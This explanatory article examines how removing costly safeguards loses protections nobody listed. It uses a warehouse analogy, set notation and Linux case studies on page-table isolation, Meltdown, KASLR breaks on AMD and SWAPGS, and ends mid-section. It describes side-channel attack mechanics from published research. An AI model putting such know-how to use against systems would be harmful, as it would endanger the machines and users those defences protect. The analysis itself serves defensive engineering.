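# Unintended loss of protection when costly safeguards are switched off

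## What an incidental protection is and why its loss goes unnoticed

Unintended loss of protection happens when people switch off, narrow or replace a safeguard, usually because it is too costly, and also lose defences that nobody had listed among its purposes. Engineers have seen this in operating systems, processors and medical machines. It could also happen with AI models, because the companies that run them use several safeguards on one system, some of them costly.

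A warehouse owner pays a night watchman to keep burglars out. On his rounds, the watchman also notices smoke and water leaks. The owner later puts up a fence with a locked gate and, expecting it to stop burglars, lets the watchman go. The wage bill falls and no burglar gets in. Then a pipe bursts on a Friday night, and the stock sits in water until Monday.

A safeguard is any mechanism that prevents, limits or detects harm, such as a watchman, a lock, a defence inside an operating system, or a filter on what an AI model may write. A threat is a particular way that harm can occur, either deliberately (an attack) or not (a fault). A safeguard's coverage is the set of all threats it stops. Its intended protection is the part of that coverage its builders had in mind, and its incidental protection is the rest. The owner hired the watchman to guard against burglary, so his ability to smell smoke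 and hear running water was incidental protection.

### The loss written as a set

Write C(s) for the coverage of a safeguard s, and D(s) for the threats its builders designed it against. The incidental protection is C(s) ∖ D(s), meaning everything in C(s) that is not also in D(s). (D(s) need not sit wholly inside C(s), since plenty of safeguards fail at part of their official job.) Let S be the set of all safeguards in place. If someone removes s, the unintended loss is

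L(s) = (C(s) ∖ D(s)) ∖ ⋃ C(t), with t running over every other safeguard in S.

So a threat belongs to L(s) if s stopped it, nobody built s for it, and none of the remaining safeguards stops it either. Here is the warehouse with a smoke detector added, three safeguards against five threats:

| Threat | Watchman | Locked gate | Smoke detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | intended | intended | no |
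| Fire | incidental | no | intended |
| Burst pipe | incidental | no | no |
| Children straying into the yard by day | no | incidental | no |
| Theft by staff | no | no | no |

The watchman protects against burglary, fire and burst pipes. Burglary is excluded because the owner hired him to prevent it, and fire is excluded because the smoke detector would still catch it. This leaves burst pipes as the only incidental protection lost without him, so L(watchman) = {burst pipe}. The same steps give L(gate) = {children in the yard}. For the smoke detector, the set is empty because it protects only against what it was built for, and even fire would stay covered without it as long as the watchman makes his rounds.

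Now suppose the owner drops the watchman and the smoke detector in the same year. Either removal alone leaves someone or something to notice a fire. Both together leave nothing. For a whole set R of removed safeguards, the newly exposed threats are

⋃ C(r) for r in R, minus ⋃ C(t) for t in S ∖ R,

and this can be larger than all the single exposures put together. The watchman's removal alone exposes the burst pipe, the detector's exposes nothing, and the pair exposes the burst pipe and fire. An owner who checks removals one at a time could approve both and never see the fire coming.

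The formula does not take into account what anybody knew. An owner may know that the watchman listens for burst pipes and let him go anyway; the lost protection is still incidental, even though the owner weighed it. The table also has a complete list of threats, which real cases lack. In practice C(s) includes threats that nobody has thought of yet, so any L(s) worked out by hand is a lower bound, even if every entry in the table is right.

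### Kernels, memory maps and side channels

Much of the evidence on incidental protection comes from processors and operating systems, and following it takes a few basic ideas.

The kernel is the privileged core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and allocates memory. Ordinary programs, such as browsers, run outside it in user space and have to ask the kernel for anything beyond their own memory. Each program has its own memory map, a private set of addresses that the processor uses page tables to translate into locations in physical memory. For speed, operating systems long included the kernel in every program's map and relied on a permission mark on each page of memory to keep the program out of the kernel's part. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018), the paper that described a serious processor flaw of that name, explains that this let the system switch between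 program and kernel without changing the map. Because the kernel needs to work on every program's data, its part of the map typically contained all of the machine's physical memory, or a large fraction of it on Windows.

Speculative execution is a second concession to speed. When a processor reaches a fork in a program and the outcome hangs on a slow read from memory, it predicts the outcome from past behaviour and runs ahead. If the prediction turns out wrong, it throws the results away. But it doesn't clean up everything, as Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, explains. Data that the processor fetched while running ahead can stay in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. (Lipp and colleagues keep the word "speculative" for guesses at forks and call the general case out-of-order execution. The wider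 sense is the useful one here.)

The data left in the cache creates a side channel, a way to learn secrets from timing, power use or other physical effects without reading them directly. Lipp and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy program that sets up an array of 256 pages, one for each value a byte can take, and then triggers an error. The next line, which should never run, accesses the page whose number matches a byte's value. The processor runs that line early, then registers the error and discards the result. The program then times a read from every page. One read is fast because that page is already in the cache. In their demonstration it was page 84, so the byte was 84. In the real attack the byte came from kernel memory, which they could read at up to 503 kilobytes per second.

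These attacks also show why a single safeguard often stops several threats. Behrens breaks them into four steps: the attacker steers the processor's run-ahead, the processor touches a secret, the secret leaves a mark in the cache or somewhere like it, and the attacker reads the mark. An attack needs all four, so a defence that blocks one step blocks every attack that takes that step in the same way, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Page-table isolation, which gives programs a memory map that omits almost all of the kernel, is one such defence. Its designers wanted to hide where the kernel sits in memory, and Lipp and colleagues found that it had the "important (but inadvertent) side effect" of impeding Meltdown. *μRL* (2025), which used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to search for new leaks, notes that page-table isolation removes only one element in the attack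 chain and leaves the hardware cause in place. The researchers switched the isolation off on Linux before demonstrating that one of their newly found mechanisms could read physical memory.

### Why people remove safeguards

People switch safeguards off mostly because they take up time, memory or money, or try users' patience. Processor security fixes are a convenient example because people have carefully measured how much they slow programs down. Behrens ran Linux with its default fixes on eight processor designs from 2014 to 2021, five from Intel and three from AMD, and then turned the fixes off one after another. (The measurements also appeared in a conference paper, *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, by Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek (2022).) On LEBench, a benchmark that constantly crosses the boundary between program and kernel, the fixes slowed older Intel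 processors by more than 30% and the latest ones by less than 3%. On Octane 2, a test of JavaScript in the browser, the slowdown stayed between 15% and 25% across the generations. On heavy computation that rarely crosses any boundary, he found no meaningful difference, usually within half a percent and never above 2%.

The temptation to switch the fixes off depends heavily on the workload. Someone with an old server and a busy kernel could regain the third of its speed that the fixes had taken, while someone running long calculations gains almost nothing and gives up just as much protection.

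Behrens drew a cautiously optimistic conclusion from the shrinking slowdown caused by the fixes, assuming that fixes for new attacks would continue to have little effect on performance. There has been at least one exception. The hardware-testing site Phoronix found that a laptop chip ran clearly slower on up-to-date Linux software than it had in December 2023. Its follow-up, *The Surprising Spectre BHI Mitigation Performance Impact On Meteor Lake*, traced a measurable slowdown in a number of workloads to a fix, released after the chip went on sale, for an attack called Branch History Injection. Phoronix's *Intel CPU Security Mitigation Costs From Haswell Through Panther Lake* (2026) is still examining the effect of such fixes, testing Intel's newest laptop processors with and without them, alongside laptops going back many generations.

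Cloud providers face a harder version of the problem, because customers who don't trust each other share the same machine. According to the abstract of *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2022), complete protection would mean flushing several of the processor's buffers very frequently and halting neighbouring cores, with an overhead it calls "unacceptable". The speakers were promoting an alternative with less overhead, so they had reason to emphasise this. Still, Linux's defaults reflect a similar judgement. Behrens notes that Linux leaves hyperthreading (two threads sharing one core) switched on even on processors where it permits leaks, because turning it off would slow them down too much. The people who made that decision weighed the loss of speed against the attacks they knew about, but they had no way to weigh the rest of C(s).

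Cost estimates also become outdated. To save time, operating systems used to delay saving a program's floating-point registers (where the processor holds numbers for decimal arithmetic) until another program needed them, but this turned out to leak data. When Linux began to save the registers every time, some workloads ran faster because modern processors have special instructions for saving them. On those machines, the delay had been weakening protection even though it no longer saved time.

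However, people sometimes keep slow safeguards even when better ones exist. Randal (2023) complains in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* that older defences remain the most popular despite their limited benefits and heavy penalties, while newer ones tend to be both more comprehensive and faster.

The other common reason for removing a safeguard is that the named threat has gone away. Intel has reserved a bit to indicate that a processor is immune to an attack called Speculative Store Bypass. Behrens writes that a set bit would mean the matching defence is "neither needed nor implemented", although in early 2022 he knew of no processor that set it. Omitting the defence is sensible as far as the named attack is concerned, but the defence is unneeded for every purpose only if C(s) contains nothing outside D(s), which somebody would have to check separately.

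### Why nothing signals the loss

Ordinary tests check that a system does what it should. A safeguard matters when a person or a fault would otherwise make the system do something it shouldn't. Ordinary tests don't create those conditions, so they all still pass after the safeguard is removed. The only results that change are those of the speed tests, which improve as everybody wanted.

Speculative leaks are an extreme case. Lipp and colleagues point out that no security problem exists at the architectural level, which defines what each instruction is supposed to do. The processor discards the forbidden value and the program computes the right answers, so those answers don't reveal the flaw. Their attack worked on Intel designs going back to at least 2010, but researchers discovered this class of attack only in late 2017.

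Documentation is of limited help. Engineers tend to name a defence after the attack that prompted it, as with Speculative Store Bypass Disable. Behrens groups Linux's default defences by attack, which is the right arrangement for finding the overhead of defending against each attack. But a reader who looks up a defence in such a list finds only D(s). Usually nobody has written down C(s), and nobody could list the undiscovered threats it includes.

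The loss is even harder to notice when safeguards are layered, meaning that several are arranged so that one can catch what another misses. The provider of an AI model might train it to refuse dangerous requests, run a classifier (a second model that scores text and can block it) on inputs and outputs, and monitor for patterns of misuse. If the provider drops the classifier, the model may well still refuse most of what the classifier used to block. In that case, measured harm hardly changes, and the lost protection is limited to the requests that only the classifier caught. Similarly, after the watchman leaves the warehouse, the smoke detector still detects fires, so the owner has no reason to notice that it is now the only safeguard that does.

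Unless someone looks for the gap by deliberately switching safeguards off and measuring what gets through, people discover it through an attack or an accident.

### Five routes to the same loss

The simplest way to lose an incidental protection is to switch safeguards off. On Linux, a single boot setting, `mitigations=off`, disables many processor fixes at once. The warehouse lost its protection against fire in the same way, when a set of safeguards was removed together.

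Narrowing a safeguard keeps it but applies it to less. Linux used to turn on the defence against Speculative Store Bypass for every program that used seccomp, a feature that lets a program limit what it can request from the kernel. Firefox uses seccomp, so it got the defence too. From version 5.16, released in January 2022, the kernel stopped doing this by default. Programs could still request the defence themselves, but Behrens found that no Firefox release up to then did, so Firefox lost the protection without any change to its own code. The defence is very slow, which is a likely motive for the change, and the practical damage may be small because the attack is hard to carry out. Whether the lost protection was incidental depends on the point of view, since it was the defence's intended purpose but a bonus for a programmer who had adopted seccomp as a sandbox.

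When a safeguard is replaced, the usual check is whether the new one handles the threats the old one was meant for, that is, whether D(old) lies inside C(new). Suppose the owner had replaced the watchman with door alarms. The alarms might catch burglars better than he did and so pass this check, but they couldn't detect running water. Finding that gap requires comparing C(old) with the combined coverage of the new safeguard and all the others, which is much harder because nobody has a full list of the threats covered.

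A fast path sends some traffic around a safeguard that is still switched on. If warehouse staff prop open a side door for night deliveries, an inspector who checks only the main gate will still find it locked. In software, a program that keeps its own pool of memory, to avoid requesting every piece from the operating system, can miss the checks that the system makes on each request. A review of settings will not find the missed checks, because no setting has changed.

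The last route is removing something that another defence relied on. Say the owner cuts the power to an unused office at night to save electricity, and the smoke detector runs off the same circuit. He has removed no safeguard at all, and he has lost one. The formula for L(s) misses this, because it treats each C(t) as fixed. To repair it, write C(t | X) for what t stops when the components X are in place. If someone then removes a component x, the exposed threats are

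⋃ C(t | X) minus ⋃ C(t | X ∖ {x}),

where the first union runs over all the safeguards in X and the second over those that remain. Here x can be anything, a power circuit included. That makes this route hard to guard against, since a reviewer who looks only at changes to safeguards won't look at the change that does the damage.

### Chesterton's fence

The usual advice about removing things of unclear use comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In his 1929 essay collection *The Thing*, a reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants it removed. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think, and to come back when he can say what the fence is for. Zarncke and Bloom, in *Chesterton's fence*, state the principle as a rule against reforming anything before understanding the reasoning behind it.

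This is good advice against plain ignorance, and the warehouse owner followed it. He knew why he had hired the watchman, and he had dealt with that reason before letting him go. The blogger jefftk (2023) describes the same problem in *Accidentally Load Bearing*, using an example from a bathroom renovation. A vertical stud in his way belonged to a closet partition he no longer needed, so under the rule he was free to remove it. But after other, ill-conceived changes to the house, the stud had come to help hold up the second floor. He reports seeing this often in complex computer systems, and recommends looking at how a part fits into the system today as well as reading the old design documents.

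Chesterton's own view was broader than the rule named after him. He lets a reformer remove the fence after showing that it had "purposes which are no longer served", which is a test of D(s) alone. But later in the same essay, he defends the family by arguing that it has uses besides the obvious one.

Extending the rule to cover every use would also cause a problem, because a reformer would have to list all of C(s) before removing anything. Nobody can complete that list, so nothing could ever be removed. Randal describes how this leads, in processors, to generations of hardware that are slowed by more and more layers of fixes but are still open to both known and new attacks.

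## Page-table isolation on processors that do not need it for Meltdown

Page-table isolation is the clearest case of a protection that people knew they were giving up. Researchers at Graz University of Technology designed it in 2017 to stop programs from working out where the kernel sits in memory. It turned out to stop Meltdown as well, which was the main reason Linux adopted it. The kernel's developers almost immediately switched it off by default on AMD processors because Meltdown doesn't work there, although page-table isolation would have closed other leaks on those processors.

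### Hiding the kernel's address

An attacker who finds a kernel bug often tries to make the kernel jump to code that is useful for the attack, which requires knowing that code's address. Kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR) puts the kernel at a new random address each time the machine starts. Linux picks from 512 positions, so a guess will almost certainly be wrong.

Randomizing the kernel's address helps only while the address stays secret. *KASLR is Dead* (Gruss, Lipp and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways for a program to find it on Intel hardware. All three depend on the old arrangement, in which every program's memory map included the kernel and a permission mark kept the program out. When a program tries to reach a kernel address, the processor looks the address up before it blocks the access, and the time this takes depends on whether anything is there. Hund and colleagues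 timed the resulting error. Jang and colleagues suppressed the error with an Intel feature called TSX, which made the timing less noisy. Some of the Graz researchers used prefetch instructions, which request data early and never cause an error.

Their remedy was to take the kernel out of the program's map. They called it KAISER, for Kernel Address Isolation to have Side channels Efficiently Removed, and ran the three attacks with and without it on a desktop with an Intel Skylake processor. The results are in processor cycles:

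| Attack | Without KAISER | With KAISER |
|---|---|---|
| Timing the error | 12,282 if the address is in use, 12,307 if not | 14,621 in both cases |
| Suppressing the error with TSX | 226 or 270 if in use, 299 if not | 300 in all cases |
| Prefetching | 212 to 515, depending on how far the lookup gets | 241 in all cases |

With KAISER, each attack gave the same reading everywhere, so the attacker learned nothing.

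All of this was about locating the kernel, not reading its contents. *KAISER*, an article published on the Linux news site LWN before Meltdown became public, also presents the work as a defence of KASLR, though it mentions rumours of further, undisclosed channels. In the notation of the previous section, D(s) contained the attacks that locate the kernel, while Meltdown was in C(s) ∖ D(s).

Linux later adopted a reworked version of KAISER under the name page-table isolation (PTI). The Linux kernel documentation's *Page Table Isolation (PTI)* introduces it as a countermeasure to attacks on the address space that programs and the kernel share, and gives Meltdown as the example. A reader of that page would take protection against Meltdown to be PTI's purpose and hiding the kernel's address to be a bonus, but its inventors designed it to hide the address, and the protection against Meltdown was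 the bonus.

### How the isolation works

PTI keeps two sets of page tables for each program and swaps them whenever control passes between program and kernel:

1. While the program runs, the processor uses a sparse set. It maps the program's own memory and the little of the kernel that the processor needs to get in and out. A lookup of nearly any other kernel address finds nothing.
2. When the program makes a request, or a device or an error interrupts it, the processor jumps to a short piece of entry code that both sets contain.
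3. The entry code writes a new value to CR3, the register that tells the processor which page tables to use. The full set, with the whole kernel in it, is now in force.
4. When the kernel has finished, exit code writes the old value back and the program continues.

At the start of step 3 the kernel can't reach most of its own memory, so it can't look up where the full set of page tables is. Gruss and colleagues solved this by placing the two top-level tables next to each other, 4 kilobytes apart, so the entry code only has to change one bit of the address in CR3.

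Another obstacle was the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent address translations so that the processor needn't look them up again. Operating systems used to mark the kernel's translations as "global" so that they stayed in the buffer when the page tables changed. Gruss, Hansen and Gregg (2018) write in *Kernel Isolation* that keeping this mark would completely undermine KAISER, since a program could still detect the leftover translations. PTI therefore leaves nearly all kernel translations unmarked, which slows the system somewhat.

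The original idea was to separate the two sides completely, keeping program memory out of the kernel's map as well. Gruss and colleagues found this impractical because Linux reads and writes a program's memory while serving the program. They left that memory in place and relied on two processor features to make it safe. SMEP stops the kernel from executing code in a program's memory, and SMAP stops it from reading or writing there by accident.

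Linux's version differs slightly in that it marks all of the program's memory as non-executable in the full set of page tables. According to the kernel documentation, this is meant to expose bugs in the exit code. If that code fails to swap the tables back, the program crashes on its next instruction. The marking also stops the kernel from executing the program's code, which is the protection SMEP provides.

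### What it costs

The kernel documentation lists the overheads of page-table isolation. The memory overhead is small, at 4 kilobytes more per process and nearly 2 megabytes for the whole system. Every trip into the kernel needs a write to CR3 on the way in and another on the way out, and each write takes on the order of a hundred cycles. A program that enters the kernel 100,000 times a second would use 20 million cycles a second on these writes, or 0.5% of a 4 GHz core, rising to 5% at a million entries a second. Giving up the global mark reduces performance by less than 1%. A later defence, against an attack called SWAPGS, came to rely on the CR3 writes.

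The largest part of the overhead depends on the hardware. On a processor without process-context identifiers (PCID), every write to CR3 empties the TLB, and the processor has to look up the addresses it needs again. PCID tags each translation to show which page tables it came from, so translations from both sets of page tables can stay in the TLB.

Gruss and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 0.28% for KAISER, and a maximum of 0.68%, using two suites of parallel programs and pgbench, a test of the PostgreSQL database. They expected larger slowdowns on older machines. In other measurements, read-only PostgreSQL tests on a Skylake processor slowed by 7–17% with PTI, and by 16–23% with PTI but without PCID. On an old laptop, Phoronix's *Further Analyzing The Intel CPU "x86 PTI Issue" On More Systems* found no reportable difference in general use and only modest slowdowns in reading and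 writing files, where the slow hard disk was the main limit. A small average is therefore a poor guide to how much a busy database server will slow down.

### The exemption for AMD

The first version of PTI in Linux treated every x86 processor as vulnerable, with a comment in the code that this was an assumption "for now". On 26 December 2017, the AMD engineer Tom Lendacky proposed a two-line patch, *Do not enable PTI on AMD processors*, to exclude AMD. He wrote that AMD processors "are not subject to the types of attacks" that PTI protects against, because they don't let a program reach privileged data, even speculatively, if the access would cause an error. Gruss, Hansen and Gregg give a slightly different explanation. They write that AMD's processors also postpone the permission check, but don't keep working with the forbidden data in the meantime.

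That rules out Meltdown. However, Lendacky's statement covered every attack PTI protects against, while his reason applied only to attacks that read data. KAISER was designed to stop attacks that find the kernel's address without reading its data.

The Intel engineer Dave Hansen objected the next morning that this was "a rather wide class of issues". He didn't want the code to declare that one vendor had never been affected and never would be, and he asked whether users could still turn PTI on. Lendacky answered that they could, with the boot setting `pti=on`. The patch entered the x86 development tree on 3 January 2018.

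Nearly six weeks later, the kernel developer Pavel Machek wrote that PTI was originally meant to protect KASLR and asked whether that was still a valid use on AMD processors. Brian Gerst replied within minutes that KASLR leaks were a much lower threat than Meltdown. Since no AMD processor supported PCID at the time, PTI would also have more overhead and less benefit there. He added that "paranoid" users could turn it on themselves.

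Thomas Gleixner, one of the maintainers of the x86 code, answered the following day. He wrote that PTI did mitigate quite a few of the attacks on KASLR and that some of these worked on AMD, but that most, including the easy ones, failed there for the same reason as Meltdown. He was conceding that the exemption gave up some protection, though the loss looked small on the evidence of February 2018.

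### What went unprotected

In 2021 Lipp, Gruss and Schwarz, who had all worked on KAISER, showed that the amount was larger. In *AMD Prefetch Attacks through Power and Time* (2022), they tested prefetch instructions on seven AMD processors from laptops, desktops and cloud servers. Prefetching never causes an error, so a program can aim it at any kernel address. On an AMD laptop chip, the instruction took 246 cycles when the lookup stopped early and up to 275 when it finished. On Intel processors the pattern was mostly reversed. The AMD chip's power use varied in the same way, and Linux 5.8 let any program read it. AMD later restricted access to these readings, and Linux 5.13 removed the driver that supplied them.

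The researchers measured all 512 candidate positions and found the kernel in 0.15 seconds on average, about as fast as the best attacks on Intel. The attack worked on several of the machines, including a virtual one in Amazon's cloud. The researchers call it the first full break of KASLR on AMD through the processor's internal behaviour. It also worked against a finer-grained version of KASLR that shuffles individual functions inside the kernel.

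The time a prefetch takes also depends on whether the TLB already holds the address, so a program can time prefetches to learn whether the kernel has used a page recently. This was enough to detect when a computer was playing music over Bluetooth, because one page of the Bluetooth driver stayed in the TLB for exactly as long as the song lasted.

The figure that drew most attention was an average leak of 52.85 bytes of kernel memory per second. The researchers combined the prefetch timing with Spectre, a family of attacks that mislead the processor's predictions so that it runs ahead with data it shouldn't access. Spectre needs a suitable weak spot in the kernel's code, which they supplied in a kernel module of their own. The experiment therefore shows that prefetch timing can carry stolen data out of the kernel, but not that an unmodified AMD machine would leak its memory. At the measured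 rate, leaking a megabyte takes more than five hours, compared with about two seconds for Meltdown at its fastest.

They then turned PTI on and repeated the attack on KASLR on a Ryzen 7 3700X. It could no longer locate the kernel, and only the small entry region still showed up in the measurements. They tested only this attack but expected PTI to stop the others too, which makes sense because all of them time prefetches of kernel addresses that PTI removes from the program's map. They recommended enabling PTI by default on AMD.

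FLARE, an existing defence with less overhead than PTI, fills the unused parts of the kernel's address range with dummy entries so that every lookup looks alike. In the researchers' test, it blocked the attack on KASLR but not the attacks that rely on monitoring the TLB, so it protected against less than PTI does. The researchers also suggested that future processors could ignore prefetches of kernel addresses. This might have almost no effect on performance, since only 16 of the 1,428 programs and libraries they checked on Ubuntu contained a prefetch instruction.

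In *Side-channels Related to the x86 PREFETCH Instruction* (2021), AMD accepts the finding, lists all AMD processors as affected and rates the severity as medium. It recommends no new mitigation, arguing that the attacks "do not directly leak data across address space boundaries". That is a fair description of the attack on KASLR, and of the Spectre experiment if "directly" excludes leaks that need a weak spot in the kernel. But by that criterion, no attack that reveals only addresses would need a new mitigation, however fast it was, so the argument doesn't address Machek's question of whether the kernel's address is worth hiding for its own sake.

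Following the researchers' advice would have slowed some workloads, as Phoronix found when it booted a Ryzen 9 5900X with `pti=on` for *The "What If" Performance Cost To Kernel Page Table Isolation*. Various ordinary programs lost at least a few percent of their performance, and switching between tasks took significantly longer. Databases and encrypted networking slowed measurably, while games hardly changed. The slowdown matters for a server, but it is hard to see what a desktop used mostly for games gains from leaving PTI off.

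### Newer Intel chips

Intel later fixed Meltdown in hardware, and Linux leaves PTI off on the fixed chips too, so the same question arises for them. *Fallout* (Canella et al., 2019) showed that Meltdown-resistant Intel processors could still leak data from the store buffer, which holds data that the processor has yet to write to memory. Under some conditions, the processor passes this data to an unauthorized read.

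The buffer also leaks addresses. As Lipp, Gruss and Schwarz summarise it, an Intel processor forwards stored data differently depending on whether a kernel address is mapped. This is the same KASLR problem as before, on chips that no longer needed PTI for its stated reason. Unmapping the kernel should remove the difference, but it might not stop the buffer from leaking data, so Fallout is only partly a case of lost protection.

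### A substitute for SMEP

The mark that catches a failed table swap also lets PTI provide the protection of SMEP, apparently by accident. Without that protection, an attacker who can redirect the kernel through a bug can make it run code from his own program's memory with full privileges. Intel processors older than the Ivy Bridge generation don't have SMEP.

On 4 January 2018 the kernel security developer Kees Cook showed, in *SMEP emulation in PTI*, what PTI's no-execute mark on program memory does on a machine without SMEP. He used a test module to make the kernel execute code from a program's memory. With PTI off, the kernel ran the code without an error, but with PTI on, the attempt caused an error and the kernel killed the process. Old machines therefore got a form of SMEP "for free", as he put it.

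Later that month, developers discussed a patch that would turn PTI off on every processor immune to Meltdown, whoever made it. Yves-Alexis Perez, a Debian developer, pointed out that PTI had the "nice side effect" of emulating SMEP on processors without it, such as Intel's low-power Atom chips. Hansen (2018), in *Do not enable PTI on processors which are not vulnerable to Meltdown*, replied that changing the default on these grounds would require "a clear list of what SMEP emulation mitigates and where". He suggested one candidate for the list, which was that an Atom processor might speculatively return from the kernel into a program's code. But he expected other fixes to address much of that, and had found nothing compelling enough to justify the downsides, especially as processors without SMEP tend to lack PCID too.

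Less than three minutes later, Arjan van de Ven, also of Intel, corrected the example. As far as he could tell, Atoms, or at least those that execute speculatively, had had SMEP for a very long time. He said SMEP was for other bugs, such as a corrupted pointer to a kernel function, and he thought the emulation was an interesting option for users to turn on against those.

Hansen was in effect asking for L(s), the threats that only PTI would stop, before he would accept its performance overhead. L(s) is the right quantity to ask for, but his request put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to keep the safeguard, and they could not list threats that nobody had discovered.

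The practical loss was probably small, because it affected only machines that are immune to Meltdown and also lack SMEP. By van de Ven's account, the only such Intel chips are very old Atoms that don't speculate. AMD's exemption also covered AMD chips older than SMEP, because its code checked only the manufacturer. Machek, Gerst and Gleixner didn't mention these older AMD chips when they discussed AMD in February, although Cook had published his demonstration by then.

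Cook himself saw more value in PTI's removal of the kernel from the program's map. When a reader asked whether anybody would still want PTI after Meltdown was fixed in hardware, he answered that this removal "kills a bunch of other side-channel attacks" and that he would keep using it.

### How arm64 handles the same choice

Linux's code for 64-bit Arm processors (arm64) treats KASLR as reason enough to use PTI. Jayachandran C's patch *arm64: Turn on KPTI only on CPUs that need it* exempted two server chips that are immune to Meltdown, but only "when KASLR is off". Under the same rule on x86, AMD users would have kept PTI unless they turned KASLR off.

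Arm later offered a cheaper way to do this job. A processor feature called E0PD makes a program's attempts to reach kernel addresses fail in constant time, so that timing them reveals nothing. Mark Brown (2019), in *arm64: Don't use KPTI where we have E0PD*, changed the kernel to rely on it. The function that makes the decision is called `kaslr_requires_kpti`, and it works roughly like this:

- If the kernel doesn't use KASLR, KASLR gives no reason for PTI.
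- If the processor has E0PD, that does the job instead.
- If the processor has a particular hardware fault that makes PTI unusable, the kernel has to go without.
- In all other cases, PTI goes on.

Some Arm systems combine different processor cores. If any core lacks E0PD, PTI stays on for the whole system. Brown also addressed Meltdown, the other known reason for PTI, saying he didn't expect chips with E0PD to be vulnerable to it.

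The developers replaced PTI carefully. They had written down its two purposes and dropped it only where something else served both. Even so, Brown describes E0PD as doing "a similar job", and the check considers only those two purposes. If PTI also stops a third kind of attack on arm64, nothing in this code would keep PTI on to stop it.

The contrast with x86 is sharper because Gruss and colleagues had thought Arm chips less exposed. Arm processors use separate registers for the page tables of programs and the kernel, and the KAISER paper suggests that this is why the prefetch attack didn't work on them. But neither arm64 patch mentions PTI's overhead on Arm, so the comparison doesn't show whether the x86 developers should have accepted the overhead on their processors.

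### The limits of PTI as a defence of KASLR

Leaving PTI off loses less protection if PTI never protected KASLR very well, and its designers acknowledged gaps. They left out an attack through the branch-target buffer, which the processor uses to predict where jumps will lead, because it didn't work on recent chips at the time and a different fix was available. They also warned that their prototype didn't close every leak of the kernel's address. For example, the entry code has to stay in the program's map, and if it sits at a fixed distance from the rest of the kernel, an attacker who finds it can work out where the rest is. They recommended mapping such code at fixed addresses that reveal nothing about the random ones.

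EntryBleed, an attack that Liu, Ravichandran and Yan published in 2023, exploits this gap in Linux. It uses prefetch timing to find the entry code on Intel processors with PTI on, and works out the kernel's position from there. The leftover signal that Lipp, Gruss and Schwarz saw on AMD processors with PTI on came from the same region. They also cite a 2020 attack by Koschel and colleagues that used the tags in the TLB to get past the isolation. Those tags keep PTI's slowdown small, so the feature that makes a processor faster with PTI can also weaken the isolation.

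PTI therefore makes the kernel's address harder to find and blocks some methods entirely, but it doesn't guarantee that the address stays secret. This supports Gerst's view that the benefit on AMD was modest. It is a weaker argument for giving up the benefit entirely, because an attacker facing PTI has to find one of the remaining gaps, while on an AMD machine without PTI he can find the address in a fraction of a second.

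### Whether it was an oversight

The AMD patch looks like an oversight when read alone. Its description omits KASLR and speed, and its conclusion is broader than its argument supports. Maintainers merged the patch eight days after Lendacky sent it, over the holidays and during an emergency.

The developers understood more than that text suggests. Gleixner had posted the PTI patches himself on 4 December 2017, under a title that included the words "was KAISER", so he almost certainly knew their original purpose. Hansen had reworked the KAISER code, and within hours of the patch he asked whether users could still turn the isolation on. When Machek asked about KASLR, he received a comparison of threats, an argument based on performance overhead and a technical explanation of which attacks work on AMD. In the SMEP case, developers discussed the side effect while the change was under review. The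 trade-off was reasoned, though for AMD the reasons appeared in writing only after the decision.

Leaving PTI off by default on AMD processors was easier to justify in February 2018 than in late 2021. In 2018, PTI slowed systems considerably, the threat was weak, and the developers knew of no easy attack on AMD. By late 2021 an easy attack existed, and Gerst's argument about PCID would apply only to processors that still lacked it, so both the security and performance arguments needed to be reviewed. But Phoronix noted in October 2021 that no kernel developer had proposed a change. A 2022 benchmark run on a new AMD Ryzen 9 7950X listed Meltdown as "Not affected" and showed no PTI among the default defences. In May 2026 the Linux kernel documentation still presented PTI as a countermeasure to attacks like Meltdown, which is a poor guide for an administrator deciding whether an AMD server could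 benefit from it.

Page-table isolation has also repeatedly mattered for attacks that nobody knew about in 2018, as with the mechanism *μRL* found in 2025.

Running the prefetch attack on KASLR with the isolation on and off could have shown the loss on AMD much earlier. The attack had been public since 2016, and KAISER's designers had already done this simple experiment on Intel. Nobody analysed the attack on AMD until Lipp, Gruss and Schwarz did, more than two years after the default changed.

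## A register write that another defence relied on

PTI writes to CR3, the register that selects the page tables, on every entry to the kernel. Since August 2019, Linux has also used that write to help defend against an attack called SWAPGS, because the write happens to stop the processor from speculatively executing the instructions after it. The kernel's developers allowed for PTI being switched off, but in June 2020 they deleted one of the writes as unnecessary, and a week later they lost a related protection while reordering some code. Both gaps stayed open until December 2021.

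### Running ahead with the wrong address

The kernel keeps separate data for each processor core and finds it through a base address in a register called GS. Programs also use GS, so when control passes to the kernel, the register still holds the program's value. The kernel then runs the SWAPGS instruction to exchange that value for its own.

An interrupt or an error can also arrive while the kernel is already running. GS then holds the kernel's value, and another swap would bring the program's value back. The entry code therefore checks where control came from and swaps only if it came from a program. As at any fork, the processor may guess the outcome and run ahead. Intel's *Speculative Behavior of SWAPGS and Segment Registers* (2019) describes two ways for the guess to go wrong:

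- In a missed swap, control came from a program, but the processor runs ahead as if the kernel had already been running. GS keeps the program's value.
- In an extra swap, the kernel was already running, but the processor runs ahead as if control had come from a program. It executes SWAPGS and puts the program's value into GS.

Either way, the kernel briefly uses a base address that an attacker may have chosen, and reads a value from memory relative to it. If the code that follows uses that value as an address, the second read leaves a mark in the cache that a program can use to work out the value. The attacker therefore needs to find a place in the kernel where such code follows the check.

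Dan Horea Luțaș and Andrei Vlad Luțaș, researchers at the security company Bitdefender, discovered the flaw, listed as CVE-2019-1125. The company announced it on 6 August 2019 in *Bypassing KPTI Using the Speculative Behavior of the SWAPGS Instruction*. The title fits the case of an extra swap because the kernel does the reading with its full memory map in force, so leaving the kernel out of the program's map doesn't prevent the read. On Linux, however, PTI turned out to help against extra swaps for a different reason.

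### The fence and its substitute

The usual fix is an instruction called LFENCE, which makes the processor finish earlier instructions, including the check, before it uses GS. The kernel needs an LFENCE on both branches. On the kernel path, which has no swap, it prevents missed swaps, and on the user path, which has one, it prevents extra swaps.

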